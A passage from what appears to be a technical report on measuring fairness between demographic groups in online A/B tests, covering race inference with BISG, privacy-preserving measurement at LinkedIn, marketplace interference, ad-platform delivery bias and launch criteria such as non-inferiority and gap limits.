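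Evaluators who lack group data can instead guess each person's group. In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues inferred job candidates' gender from their first names, mostly using US government records of how often each name is given to boys and girls. The guesses matched 95% of 5,700 labels that two of the researchers assigned by hand. But those two had only full names and some profile pictures, so their labels were partly guesses too.

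Wrong labels usually make a gap look smaller, because they mix the groups together. If the errors are unrelated to the outcome,

measured gap = true gap × (1 − share of "A" labels that are wrong − share of "B" labels that are wrong)

If two groups are the same size and 5% of each is mislabelled, the measured gap is 90% of the true one. A true gap of 2.0 points would appear as 1.8.

The loss is much greater when one group is small. In the job-alert experiment, mislabelling 5% of each group would move 45,000 people from group A into group B and only 5,000 the other way, so almost a third of the people labelled B would really belong to A. The measured effect gap would drop from 0.6 points to 0.4, and the power to detect it would fall from about 90% to about 70%.

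If errors in guessing people's group are related to the outcome, the measured gap between groups can be too large or too small. For example, when race is guessed partly from location, the effects of a job shortage that hurts everyone in an area may be wrongly attributed to race.

### Estimating race from surnames and location

LinkedIn does use location. Its system relies on Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which combines two sets of US census tables. One gives the racial make-up of people with each surname, and the other shows where each racial group lives. For surname s and location g, the probability that a person belongs to group r is

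P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σᵣ [ P(r | s) × P(g | r) ]

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black, and the share of the country's Black population living in a certain area is four times the share of its white population living there. Someone with that surname who lives in the area has a probability of being Black of 0.4 × 4 / (0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1) ≈ 73%. The formula assumes that surname and location are unrelated within each racial group, which is probably not quite true.

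LinkedIn then counts this person as 0.73 of a member in the average for Black users and 0.27 in the average for white users, rather than labelling them Black. This avoids storing a racial label that may be wrong, but it can severely shrink measured gaps. For example, suppose two racial groups of equal size have application rates of 10% and 8%. If half of all users have an 80% chance of being in the first group and the other half have an 80% chance of being in the second, the weighted averages are 9.36% and 8.64%, so a true gap of 2 percentage points appears as 0.72. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that measured disparities shrink towards zero when many people have uncertain probabilities.

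The system also keeps the people who run the test from seeing who has which race and which results. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) set out the basic design, and the 2026 paper describes a working version. The responsible AI team holds the race probabilities and the product team holds the model's results. A measurement then goes roughly as follows:

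1. Both teams encrypt the member IDs, each with its own key. The order of encryption makes no difference, so they can match records without seeing whose they are.
2. The product team encrypts its results with a method that still allows addition and multiplication by known numbers. The responsible AI team can therefore compute the weighted totals without reading any individual result.
3. The product team decrypts only the totals, and both teams delete the individual records.

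LinkedIn also replaces about 5% of the survey answers with a random different category, which gives every respondent some deniability.

Osoba and colleagues checked the encrypted calculation on artificial data with known answers and found it accurate to within 0.0003. This test confirmed the arithmetic but did not measure how accurately BISG estimates race. They also report that testing and debugging the system took at least ten times as much effort as it would for an ordinary one.

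LinkedIn has used the system on two ranking models and found no statistically significant racial bias in either. For the first, which ranks members, the test combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members because six separate groups would have left too few neighbouring pairs in the rankings to compare. For the second, which recommends items, LinkedIn compared the quality of recommendations for all six groups and would have reported a disparity only if the groups' confidence intervals did not overlap. That standard is strict, since two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the groups is significant. Some strictness is reasonable because, with 15 pairs of groups, a difference is more likely to look significant by chance. But BISG also shrinks the measured gaps, and the intervals leave out its errors. The results are therefore decent evidence against a large racial gap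 among the members tested, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

### Adding noise to group labels

Live experiments create a further privacy problem because there are so many of them. Two tests on almost the same users could reveal the race of someone who was in only one of them, even if the company published only averages. Companies can add noise to each result, but this protection soon weakens when they run hundreds of experiments a day and the characteristic rarely changes.

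Friedberg and Rogers (2022), in *Privacy Aware Experimentation over Sensitive Groups*, propose adding noise to the labels once and using the same noisy labels in every experiment. With two groups, the computer keeps each person's true label with probability

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and otherwise switches it. A smaller ε gives more privacy. When ε is 1, about 27% of the labels are wrong, and nobody can be sure of any individual's group.

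If the two groups have the same average, mixing them changes nothing, so an ordinary test still gives the right rate of false alarms. If the averages differ, ordinary confidence intervals are centred on a value smaller than the true gap. With equal groups and ε at 1, a gap of 2.0 points appears as 0.92 points. Friedberg and Rogers correct for this using the known rate of switching. Their method also estimates how far an A/B test changed the gap between groups, and in simulations its intervals contained the true change when the ordinary ones missed it. The correction cannot restore the lost precision, so for equal groups at this level of privacy, a team would need nearly five times as many users to estimate a gap as precisely as with the true labels.

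With more than two groups, even the ordinary test for a difference can go wrong. Suppose two groups have the same high average and everyone else has a lower one. If one of the two is smaller, the switched labels lower its measured average more, and the test may show a difference between the two groups that doesn't exist.

Friedberg and Rogers worked at LinkedIn, but the company ruled out this kind of permanent table for race. Osoba and colleagues explain that it did not want to store lasting links between members and racial labels, especially deliberately false ones. Instead, LinkedIn's system creates new probabilities for each measurement. That protects members from a leaked table, but every fairness check needs its own encrypted calculation. The two published measurements are of ranking models rather than A/B tests.

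### Stopping an experiment that harms a minority

An experiment that harms people should end early, but small groups are hardest to assess at the start. If the job-alert company first gave the new model to 5% of its users, only 5,000 of them would be in group B, so a fall in that group's application rate from 8% to 7.4% would probably go unnoticed.

Checking more often raises the risk of a false alarm. A team that checks a harmless change ten times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant result will raise a false alarm about 19% of the time. Stopping tests prevent this by requiring stronger evidence at early checks. With a single check halfway through, the O'Brien–Fleming test, common in clinical trials, requires harm of at least 2.37 standard errors to stop at that check, instead of the usual 1.64 for a one-sided test.

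Teams normally apply early-stopping tests to the average effect across all participants. In *Should I Stop or Should I Go*, Adam, Yin and colleagues (2023) simulated trials with 2,000 participants and one halfway check. When the treatment harmed a tenth of the participants and did not affect the rest, the O'Brien–Fleming test stopped the trial less than 20% of the time, even if the harm was one standard deviation.

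Across the first 1,000 participants, the average harm is only 0.1 standard deviations, or about 1.6 standard errors. Among the roughly 100 people who are vulnerable to harm, the average harm is about five standard errors. A test on those people alone would almost always stop the trial, but the experimenters may not know who they are.

Adam and colleagues' method, CLASH, tries to find out. In the first step, it trains a model to predict the treatment's effect on each participant from recorded characteristics, such as age or region. It then gives the participant a weight that represents the probability of harm:

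w = 1 − Φ( (δ − τ) / σ )

Here τ is the predicted harm, σ is its standard error, δ is the smallest harm the experimenters care about, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If δ is 0.1 and σ is 0.2, a participant with a predicted harm of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.98, one with no predicted effect gets 0.31, and one with a predicted benefit of 0.3 gets 0.02. CLASH never uses a participant's own outcome to set their weight. Otherwise, people who did badly by chance would get high weights and trigger false alarms.

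In the second step, CLASH runs an ordinary stopping test with weighted averages:

weighted harm = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ in the treatment group − Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ in the control group

where y is the harmful outcome. People who are probably unharmed now count for little, so they no longer hide the harm to others. In simulations with 4,000 participants, an eighth of whom were vulnerable, CLASH stopped harmful trials much more often than the standard tests did. For large harms, it did as well as a test that knew in advance whom to look at, and it stopped harmless trials no more often than the standard tests.

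The researchers also replayed a technology company's 2022 A/B test of a software update on 500,000 people. In the full data, the update made the product much worse in one of eight regions, slightly worse in three, no different in two and better in two. With a check after every 20,000 participants, CLASH stopped at 40,000 and the standard test at 60,000. A test restricted to the worst-affected region also stopped at 40,000. By stopping earlier than the standard test, CLASH would have spared roughly 10,000 people the update, a useful but modest benefit. Because the standard test also detected the harm, this case is not evidence that CLASH can find harms that a test of the average effect would never detect.

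CLASH needs a fair amount of data. It performed poorly in simulations with only 200 participants, and in others with 500 recorded characteristics. In smaller samples drawn from the software experiment, where 29% of users were in the harmed region, it clearly outperformed the standard test only when there were about 40,000 participants or more. It also cannot find a harmed group unless the recorded characteristics help identify it. If an update hurt one racial group and the data held nothing related to race, CLASH would give everyone similar weights.

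Adam and colleagues leave the decision to the experimenters, who may stop the trial for everyone, stop it only for the harmed group, or continue if the harm is minor and the benefit large. If the harmed group is a region, stopping the trial only there complicates the final analysis, because the treatment group then contains fewer people from that region than the control group does. The experimenters have to reweight the results so that a difference between regions doesn't look like an effect of the update.

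## When users in an experiment affect one another

Most of the calculations so far assume that a user's outcome depends only on which version that user gets. LinkedIn's site-wide estimates of inequality make a similar assumption about people outside the experiment. These assumptions can fail when users compete for the same jobs, send messages to the same people or produce data that trains both versions. Statisticians call such effects between users interference. Interference is a particular problem for fairness checks because a company often owes fairness to people it hasn't randomly assigned to a version.

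Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues distinguish the members who view recommendations from the members whom the system recommends. All viewers should get decent recommendations, and equally qualified recommended members should get equal opportunities. In candidate search, the viewers are recruiters and the recommended members are candidates. In *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) describe a more representative ranking that they built for LinkedIn Talent Search. A company testing a new ranking like this can easily assign each recruiter to one version, but every candidate can appear in searches under both.

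### What a comparison of recruiters can measure

Suppose 1,000 recruiters each message ten candidates a week. Three of the ten are women under the old ranking and four under the new one. In an experiment with half the recruiters on each version, those on the new ranking send women 2,000 messages a week and the rest send them 1,500. If there are 500 women, each gets seven messages on average, four from recruiters on the new ranking and three from recruiters on the old. The average would be eight after a full launch and six without one. No woman is in either situation during the experiment, so the company has no treated women to compare with untreated ones.

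It can still compare the recruiters. Those on the new ranking each contact one more woman, which implies that a full launch would add 1,000 messages to women. This estimate is correct because whom a recruiter contacts depends only on the list that recruiter sees.

Replies are harder to assess. Suppose the 500 women have time for only 1,400 replies a week in total, however many messages they receive. The men have time to spare and answer half of the messages they receive. During the experiment, the women choose at random which messages to answer, so four sevenths of their replies go to recruiters on the new ranking.

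| Replies per recruiter per week | From women | From men |
|---|---|---|
| All recruiters on the old ranking | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| All recruiters on the new ranking | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| True effect of a full launch | 0 | −0.5 |
| Experiment: recruiters on the old ranking | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| Experiment: recruiters on the new ranking | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Measured effect | +0.4 | −0.5 |

In the experiment, women appear to gain 0.4 replies per recruiter, but the recruiters on the new ranking have only taken those replies from the other recruiters. The effect gap in women's favour therefore appears to be 0.9 when it is really 0.5. A full launch would still narrow the gap between men and women, but only by reducing replies for men, with no gain for women.

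Competition between recruiters has the same effect on hires. If a candidate can accept only one job, each woman hired through the new ranking is unavailable to recruiters using the old one, which makes the old ranking look worse than it is.

The bias can also go the other way. A new ranking might spread messages over more women and relieve a popular few, who would then have more time to answer everybody, including recruiters on the old ranking. The control results would improve too, and the experiment would understate the benefit. For the effect gap, what matters is the difference between the groups:

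bias in the effect gap = bias in the effect on women − bias in the effect on men

The two biases cancel only if interference distorts both effects equally, which is unlikely when one group is in much greater demand.

*The Double Diagonal Estimator* (Chawla and Syrgkanis, 2026) cites earlier theory on when it is safe to randomise one side of a market. Randomising customers works when customers are very scarce relative to listings, and randomising listings works when listings are the scarce side. Here recruiters are the customers and candidates are the listings, so comparing recruiters gives the right answer for men, who have time to spare, but the wrong one for women. Most markets are somewhere in between. *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (2020) notes that buyers' budgets and sellers' stock are always limited, so an ordinary experiment on either side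 has some bias.

### Keeping the versions apart

One remedy is to assign whole clusters, such as cities, to each version instead of assigning recruiters individually. If recruiters seldom search outside their own city, each candidate hears from recruiters on only one version, and the company can compare candidates directly. Messages between cities bring back part of the original bias, usually in the same direction.

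Ha-Thuc, Dutta and colleagues (2020) note in *A Counterfactual Framework for Seller-Side A/B Testing on Marketplaces* that clusters could work for a company like Uber, because passengers and drivers meet in the same city. But clusters are almost useless for Airbnb, where someone in Asia may book a house in Europe. Remote jobs have the same problem.

Clusters also waste a lot of data, because people in the same city tend to have similar outcomes. If n recruiters are divided into clusters of m, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same cluster, the experiment is only as precise as one with this many independent recruiters:

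n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 1,000 recruiters spread evenly across 20 cities, with an intracluster correlation (ρ) of 0.05, the effective sample size is about 290. The problem can be worse for a small group. If nearly all its members live in three cities and a coin flip decides each city's version, there is a one in four chance that all three cities get the same version, leaving almost no members on the other version for comparison. Pairing similar cities and assigning one of each pair to each version would reduce this risk.

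Another remedy is a switchback experiment, in which the whole platform alternates between the old version and the new one, usually every hour (*Experimental Design for Matching*, 2026). Recruiters on different versions therefore never compete at the same time. The design assumes that the effects of one period end before the next begins. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) gives a counterexample in which a shopper sees a product under one version and buys it under the other. Demand also changes over time for reasons unrelated to either version, as umbrella sales do in a rainy season.

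Recruitment is too slow for hourly switching. Even with daily switching, a woman answering a week's messages would again find about four from new-ranking days for every three from old-ranking days. If the company credited each reply to the version that produced the message, it would overstate women's gain as before. Monthly switching would give inboxes time to clear, but a year would contain only 12 periods. In other cases, delayed responses blur the difference between the two versions, which shrinks the measured effect for both groups, especially the one that responds more slowly. The effect gap could therefore come out too large or too small.

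### Ranking candidates as if the launch had happened

The company could instead randomise the candidates, but it can't simply score a random 1% of them with the new model, keep the old scores for everyone else, and sort the list. Ha-Thuc and colleagues show why this fails, using a boost for first-time sellers on Facebook Marketplace. The boost helps a seller more when few competitors have it, so a 1% test would overstate its effect at full launch.

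Suppose a woman ranks twelfth under the old model. If the new model raises only her score during the test, she moves up to eighth. After launch it raises every woman's score, so three other women overtake her and she ranks eleventh. A recruiter who contacts the top ten would contact her during the test but not after launch. The test therefore overstates both the gain to women and the effect gap in their favour.

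Ha-Thuc and colleagues solve this by giving each person in the test the position they would have if everyone were on the same version. For candidate search, the steps would be:

1. Rank all the candidates with the old model, and rank them all again with the new one.
2. Put each treated candidate where the new ranking puts them. The woman above goes in eleventh place.
3. Put each control candidate where the old ranking puts them.
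4. Fill the remaining places with everybody else, in the old order.

If two candidates need the same place, the system chooses at random which one moves down. This rarely happens when the treatment and control groups each contain 1% of candidates. The chance that the top ten includes candidates from both groups is about (1 − 0.99¹⁰)² ≈ 0.9%, and most of those lists have no clash.

In the example, this design also correctly measures zero effect on women's replies. A treated woman receives eight messages for every six that a control woman receives, but both answer the same number.

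Facebook checked the method by launching the boost to the remaining 98% of sellers halfway through a test. The share of sellers who received at least one message on a given day was around 2.5% higher in the treatment group both before and after the launch. A separate test that randomised buyers gave consistent results for the number of messages. These results are good evidence that the positions were right, at least for a simple boost.

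The main drawback is low statistical power. If a group makes up a tenth of all candidates, its members in a 1% treatment sample are only one in a thousand of all candidates. Nandy, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *A/B Testing for Recommender Systems in a Two-sided Marketplace*, therefore extended the idea to samples of any size. In the most accurate version of their method, UniCoRn, both models rank every candidate. The system gives each candidate the rank from the model they were assigned to, sorts by those ranks and breaks ties at random. Even if the two rankings are exact opposites, a candidate's average position is within half a place of the correct one, though their position in an individual list can be further off.

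Scoring everybody twice takes a lot of computation, so LinkedIn used a lighter version that leaves control members where they are and reorders only the treated members among their own places. LinkedIn used it to test a change to how the site shortlists people to recommend as new contacts. The old rule counted shared contacts, which favoured people with large networks, while the new one used the proportion of a person's network that was shared. The number of recommended members who visited in a given week rose by 0.51%.

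That figure is too low because only 40% of the site's viewers could take part, as other experiments were using the rest. The lists shown to those other viewers were the same for treated and control members, which dilutes the difference between them. The same dilution would make an effect gap look too small. Nandy and colleagues also acknowledge that their design misses changes in viewers' overall attention. If a better ranking led recruiters to contact twelve candidates instead of ten, treated and control candidates would both benefit, and comparing them would not reveal the gain.

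The rule for breaking ties can also bias an experiment. Wang and Ba (2023), in *Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems*, consider a test with 5% of people in treatment and 95% in control. If a fair coin settles ties, the few treated people seldom get the top places that the new ranking would give them, which biases the test against the new ranking. If the new ranking helped women, the test would understate how much. Wang and Ba propose giving the smaller group better odds in a tie.

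Even when positions are correct, early results can affect later rankings. Some advertising systems pace an advertiser's spending, for instance by ranking its advertisements lower once they have appeared often. In *Seller-Side Experiments under Interference Induced by Feedback Loops in Two-Sided Platforms*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2024) found that such feedback can make these tests misleading. The direction of the bias in an effect gap would depend on which group's advertisers or candidates the system had already favoured.

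### Randomising both sides

Some changes, such as adding a badge to a candidate's profile, do not alter the ranking. For such changes, the company can randomise recruiters and candidates separately, and show the badge only when a treated recruiter views a treated candidate. Comparing the four resulting kinds of recruiter-candidate pair helps to reveal interference.

The simplest estimate compares the treated pairs with all the others. Chawla and Syrgkanis prove that, in their model of a market, this estimate overstates the effect of a small improvement because treated pairs take bookings from the rest. Their alternative compares all bookings of treated listings with all bookings of control listings, whoever the customer was. It understates the effect, so the true effect lies between the two estimates. The alternative is more accurate unless customers find not booking more than about twice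 as attractive as the platform's options.

These bounds are for a whole market. Even if they also hold for each group, they may not narrow down the effect gap much. If the effect on women is between 0.1 and 0.5 points and the effect on men is between 0.1 and 0.3, the effect gap could be anything from −0.2 to 0.4.

*Regression Adjustments for Double Randomization in Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) describes an assumption called local interference. Under this assumption, the outcome for a buyer and a seller may depend on the pair's own treatment and on the shares of buyers and sellers treated, but not on which others are treated. The assumption would fail if, for instance, one very large employer could outbid everyone else. Wang and Ba add that randomising both sides doesn't work for rankings, since moving one candidate up a recruiter's list moves another down.

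### Learning from the same data

Two versions can interfere even if their users never compete, because many systems keep retraining on recent behaviour and pool the data from both arms. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the result symbiosis bias. In a simple version of their model,

bias = benefit from the old version's data − benefit from the new version's data

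where each benefit is how much better the recommendations would become if the whole system learned from that version's users.

Suppose the old job-alert model has little data on what group B wants, and 8% of the group applies each week. A new model shows group B more kinds of job. This variety lowers the application rate by 0.2 points, but after a full launch the extra data would raise it by 1 point, for a net rate of 8.8%. In an experiment with half the users on each model, there is half as much new data, and both models learn from it. Group B's rate becomes 8.5% under the old model and 8.3% under the new one. The new model therefore seems to lower group B's rate by 0.2 points, although launching it to everyone would raise the rate by 0.8 points.

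If group A already has plenty of data, the estimate for group A will be roughly right, and the whole error will show up in the effect gap. The reverse is just as dangerous, because a new model that stops experimenting on group B can look good in a test while it learns from the old model's data, then get worse after launch, when that data stops coming in.

Li and colleagues show mathematically when pooled data can make the worse algorithm look better. For the algorithms they study, this happens when the worse one fails because it experiments too little, but not when it fails because it experiments too much. They suggest a check that needs no separate data, which is to give more users to the apparent winner. If the average across all users gets worse, the apparent winner is probably the worse algorithm. In the example, the old model appears to win, but raising its share of users from 50% to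 90% would lower group B's overall application rate from 8.4% to 8.08%.

Some field evidence supports symbiosis bias. In a live test that assigned countries to versions of a large recommendation system, the new version promoted recently published content. Users in control countries also engaged more with such content if their tastes overlapped with those of treated countries. This is only a correlation, but leaking data would produce the same pattern.

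The company could train each version only on its own users' data. In the job-alert example, group B's rates would then be 8.3% under the new model and 8.0% under the old one. This difference has the right sign, but it is smaller than the gain would be after launch, because the new model has only half the data it would have then. This is likely to affect small groups most, since they have little data to begin with. Separate training also requires more computing and engineering.

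Brennan and colleagues simulated three designs: separate data, clusters of similar users, and separate sets of both users and items. All three reduced the bias. In their main comparison, splitting both users and items worked best and clustering worked worst, but clustering did not add a new bias by leaving the models with too little data.

### When an advertising platform chooses who sees each version

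When a company tests two job advertisements on a platform such as Facebook, the platform randomly decides which advertisement each user is eligible to see. Its algorithm then shows each advertisement to the eligible users most likely to respond to it. Researchers call this divergent delivery, and it means the test is not an ordinary randomised experiment, although the company may think it is. Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025), in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests*, criticise how marketing research has described such tests.

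In *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, Braun and Schwartz (2024) saw the problem while testing recruitment advertisements for the City of Detroit. The targeting settings included both men and women, but women made up 52.2% of the people who saw advertisements for domestic violence officers and 47.4% of those who saw ones for patrol officers.

Reporting men and women separately doesn't solve this. Suppose women who are actively looking for work apply 10% of the time after seeing advertisement 1, and other women apply 2% of the time. Advertisement 2 has higher rates for both groups, at 11% and 3%. If the platform shows advertisement 1 to equal numbers of both groups, 6% of the women will apply. If active job-seekers make up only a quarter of the women who see advertisement 2, 5% will apply. The better advertisement looks worse for women, and the company can't correct the comparison because it doesn't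 know who was looking for work. The bias in an effect gap could go in either direction.

Divergent delivery is common. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, compared the two audiences in each of 181,890 A/B tests on characteristics such as age, gender and the platform's own summary of each user's interests. In 22% of these comparisons, the averages differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation. The figure was only 0.16% in 3,204 tests of another kind, where Meta withheld the advertisement from a random control group. Those tests can measure what one advertisement achieves among the people the algorithm picks for it but, as Braun and Schwartz point out, comparing the results for two advertisements still means comparing different audiences.

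Burtch and colleagues, four of whom work at least part-time for Meta, argue that divergent delivery is intentional and useful. An advertiser usually wants to know how a campaign will perform with the platform's targeting, and the A/B test shows that. A fairness team may also want to know this, since unequal delivery can itself be the harm, as it was when fewer women saw Lambrecht and Tucker's science careers advertisement. But with divergent delivery, the team could not attribute a difference in applications to the wording or the picture.

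To isolate the effect of the content, Burtch and colleagues recommend giving both advertisements the same budget, audience, schedule and manually chosen placement, and setting the platform to maximize reach instead of clicks or sales. They found no clear imbalance in the 20 past tests that came close to these conditions, or in one they ran themselves. They also suggest distrusting any test in which the audiences' average age or gender differs by more than 1.5 standard errors, though passing that check does not rule out hidden differences.

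## Criteria for the launch decision

Once the job-alert company trusts its estimates, it still has to decide whether to launch the new model, which raises applications by 0.6 points in group A and has no effect on them in group B. It should choose its criteria before it sees the results, because a team that chooses afterwards can usually find a criterion that its favourite model passes.

### Three criteria for group results

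A company can limit what a launch does to groups in three ways:

1. A loss limit: no group's outcome may fall by more than a set margin.
2. A gap limit: the gap between groups may not widen.
3. A minimum standard: every group's outcome must reach a set level.

Each criterion has to allow for chance. For a loss limit, the usual method is a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one. The company picks a non-inferiority margin m, the largest loss it will accept, and launches only if the data rule out anything worse:

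effect in group g − 1.645 × standard error > −m, for every group g

The factor 1.645 makes this a one-sided test at the 5% level, so a change whose true effect on a group is a loss of m points has a 5% chance of passing that group's test. Group B's estimated effect is 0 with a standard error of 0.17 points, so its lower bound is about −0.28. Group A's lower bound is +0.49. With a margin of 0.3 points, both bounds are above −0.3 and the new model passes, but only narrowly for Group B.

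The gap limit applies to the upper bound on the effect gap. Even a company that wants no widening has to allow a small margin, because no experiment can prove that a change is exactly zero. The effect gap is 0.6 points with a standard error of 0.18, so the upper bound of 0.9 exceeds an allowed margin of 0.3 and the model fails. The lower bound is about +0.3, so the gap almost certainly grew, and more data would be unlikely to change the result.

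A minimum standard does not depend on the old model's results. Group B's application rate under the new model is 8.0%, with a lower bound of 7.8%, so the model would meet a minimum of 7.5%.

The table adds the levelling-down model from earlier, which cuts group A's rate from 10% to 8% and leaves group B at 8%. For each model, the loss limit and the gap limit lead to opposite decisions.

| | New model | Levelling-down model |
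|---|---|---|
| No group loses more than 0.3 points | Pass | Fail |
| Gap widens by no more than 0.3 points | Fail | Pass |
| Every group reaches 7.5% | Pass | Pass |

Many companies use a weaker test than any of these. Alcain, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Neutral Is Not Free*, report that most experimentation platforms classify a change as safe if the confidence interval for its effect contains zero. If group B had only 5,000 users on each model, a measured fall from 8.0% to 7.1% would count as safe under that rule. The rule lets through more harm when the group is smaller, whereas a non-inferiority test blocks a change when there is too little data to rule out a serious loss.

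That protection requires a large sample. With a margin of 0.3 points, the test would block the new model almost half the time even if the model had no effect on group B. Reaching the usual 80% power would take about 101,000 group B users on each model, twice as many as there are. Alcain and colleagues say that teams often abandon non-inferiority tests for this reason and go back to checking whether the interval contains zero. The job-alert company could instead run the experiment for longer or accept a margin of about 0.43 points. With a wider margin, the company would at least be explicit about how much loss it is prepared to risk.

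### Which criterion should decide

The product manager argues for launching because group A gains and group B loses nothing. This is also the best argument for letting the loss limit decide. A strict gap limit would also block many useful changes, because nearly every change helps some groups more than others and a large enough experiment will detect the difference.

The argument for the gap limit is strongest when people compete. Suppose employers fill 9,800 jobs a week from the service's applicants and choose among them without regard to group. Under the old model, 90,000 people in group A and 8,000 in group B apply, and group B gets 800 of the jobs. Under the new model, group A has 95,400 applicants and group B still has 8,000, so group B gets about 758 jobs. Group B's application rate has not changed, but its members get about 5% fewer jobs.

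A loss limit also doesn't stop a gap from growing with each launch. Five changes like this one would widen the gap from 2 points to 5, and each could pass. This pattern is quite likely, because engineers who choose models by their average effect get nine tenths of their evidence from group A.

The choice between the loss limit and the gap limit should therefore depend on whether one group's gain harms the other. If it doesn't, as with a more interesting news feed, the company should base the launch decision on the loss limit and investigate any wider gap. If the groups compete, the company should measure what they are competing for. Until it can, the gap limit is the safer criterion. This favours holding back the new job-alert model, at least until the company knows how the extra applications affect job offers.

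A minimum standard is useful in both cases because it detects gradual decline. Ten launches that each lowered group B's rate by 0.1 points would take it from 8% to 7%, though each drop would be well within a 0.3-point margin. The last five launches would fail a minimum of 7.5%.

Some companies review a launch that breaches these limits instead of rejecting it automatically. *AgentX* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents develop and test changes to a recommender. When a change breaches a guardrail, people review it and can approve a moderate loss if the gain is large enough. That is reasonable when the choice is between more clicks and slightly slower pages, but riskier when the guardrail protects a small group. If the new model had lowered group B's application rate by a full percentage point, 1,000 fewer of its members would have applied each week, compared with 5,400 more in group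 A, and a reviewer who looked only at the totals would have approved the launch.

### Combining several guardrails

A company that checks ten groups has at least ten guardrails, and the number affects how often a good change can pass. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, explain how Spotify turns many results into one recommendation. Spotify recommends a launch only if the change meets four conditions:

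1. At least one success measure, such as minutes of music played, improves significantly.
2. Every guardrail, such as minutes of podcasts played, passes a non-inferiority test.
3. No measure gets significantly worse.
4. No check on the experiment itself fails, such as a check that each version received the intended share of users.

A change can meet the second condition and fail the third. If group A's application rate fell by 0.15 points, the lower bound would be about −0.25, within a margin of 0.3. But with 450,000 users on each model, a fall of that size is more than two standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

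Spotify's guardrails cover all users, but the same mathematics works with a separate guardrail for each group. Running more tests usually requires a stricter threshold for each, but guardrails are an exception because a change has to pass all of them. A model that worsens group B's results by more than the margin has at most a 5% chance of passing group B's test, and adding tests for other groups cannot raise its chance of passing overall. Success measures do need the stricter threshold, since a chance improvement on any one of them would be enough to count as a success.

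The real difficulty is that harmless changes fail. If each of ten independent guardrails has 80% power, the chance that a harmless change passes them all is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Correlation between measures can soften this when the same people contribute to all of them. Separate groups contain different people, so their results are nearly independent and the calculation applies almost in full. To keep 80% power for the whole decision, Schultzberg and colleagues raise the power of each test to

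1 − 0.2/(G + 1)

where G is the number of guardrails and the extra 1 is for the success measures. (Conditions 3 and 4 require a little more.) For the job alert's two groups, each test would need about 93% power. With a 0.3-point margin, that means about 162,000 group B users on each model, more than three times the actual number.

A company that checks many small groups therefore can't set a tight margin for each one and still expect to launch often. It can merge groups, as LinkedIn did when it tested a ranking model for racial bias, or allow wider margins for the smallest ones. Both options reduce protection for people in small groups, who were already hard to protect.

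Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics*, a shorter account for engineers, says that without an explicit rule, decisions become ad hoc and vary widely between experiments. The company accepts that the rule will not suit every case, for instance when a decision depends partly on things the experiment cannot model. The advantage of a written rule is that a team has to explain any exception.

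### LinkedIn's division of responsibility

The new job-alert model passed a fairness test in development and then widened the gap, so someone has to own each result. LinkedIn assigns them to different people. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues summarise its approach in an equation:

AI Fairness = Equal AI Treatment + Product Equity

Under LinkedIn's framework, engineers are responsible for equal treatment. For models that allocate something scarce, such as places in a recruiter's search results, equal treatment means predictive parity. For other models, such as those that recommend jobs to members, the company checks whether the quality of service for each group meets an absolute minimum. The hypothetical job alert seems closer to the second case, so it would probably have to meet such a minimum, though the paper gives no figure for one.

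Product equity covers efforts across the whole product to make outcomes more equal. For example, LinkedIn tells recruiters when women are underrepresented in a search and lets them hide candidates' names and photographs. LinkedIn also counts the representative ranking built by Geyik and colleagues as product equity, even though it directly changes the order of candidates.

The paper gives practical reasons for the split. Engineers may not know enough about a product's social context to decide how far to favour one group. Models also change and may not be maintained, so an adjustment that once helped a group can later do harm that nobody notices. A visible product feature is easier to supervise than such an adjustment.

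Critics object that equal treatment preserves existing inequality, a criticism Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues call valid. If members of a group have seldom used the site, the training data contains few good outcomes for them, and the model gives them low scores. A well-qualified person in that group then stays near the bottom of the list or never appears, so the model never gets the data that would correct the low score.

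LinkedIn's reply is to use exploration. The model could keep predictive parity in 95% of sessions and use the other 5% to show people who may be qualified but for whom it lacks data. Training on their results would gradually improve its ordinary scores. In the paper's example, an AI researcher's recommended contacts start as 75 men and 25 women. The paper would consider exploration a success if it led to 75 men and 40 women, because women's share would rise without any man losing his place.

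Exploration would also help a service that had wrongly stopped sending a kind of job to group B, as in the earlier retraining example. If 5% of 10,000 weekly sessions still showed that kind of job, the service would collect 4,000 observations in eight weeks. It could then estimate a true application rate of 5% to within about 0.7 percentage points, enough to show that the rate was above the 4% cutoff.

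Exploration cannot correct for recruiters who reply less often to equally qualified women, because more data will confirm the model's low scores for women. The authors also warn that if exploration settled at 70% men and 30% women, nobody could be sure whether the split reflected the qualified population or the model's inability to learn more about women. They suggest favouring candidates whose scores are uncertain, or raising a group's scores a little and checking whether its results justify the increase. The 75-to-25 example is hypothetical, and the paper reports no experiment in which exploration narrowed a gap.

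LinkedIn's division of fairness work between engineers and the product team makes clear what engineers must check, but a launch can pass their check for equal treatment without anyone applying a firm test for equity. LinkedIn described equal treatment in detail and left the details of its equity strategy for later work. A company that copies this division should give the product team its own criterion, such as a limit on the gap between groups, and the power to delay a launch.

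### When a development test can replace an experiment

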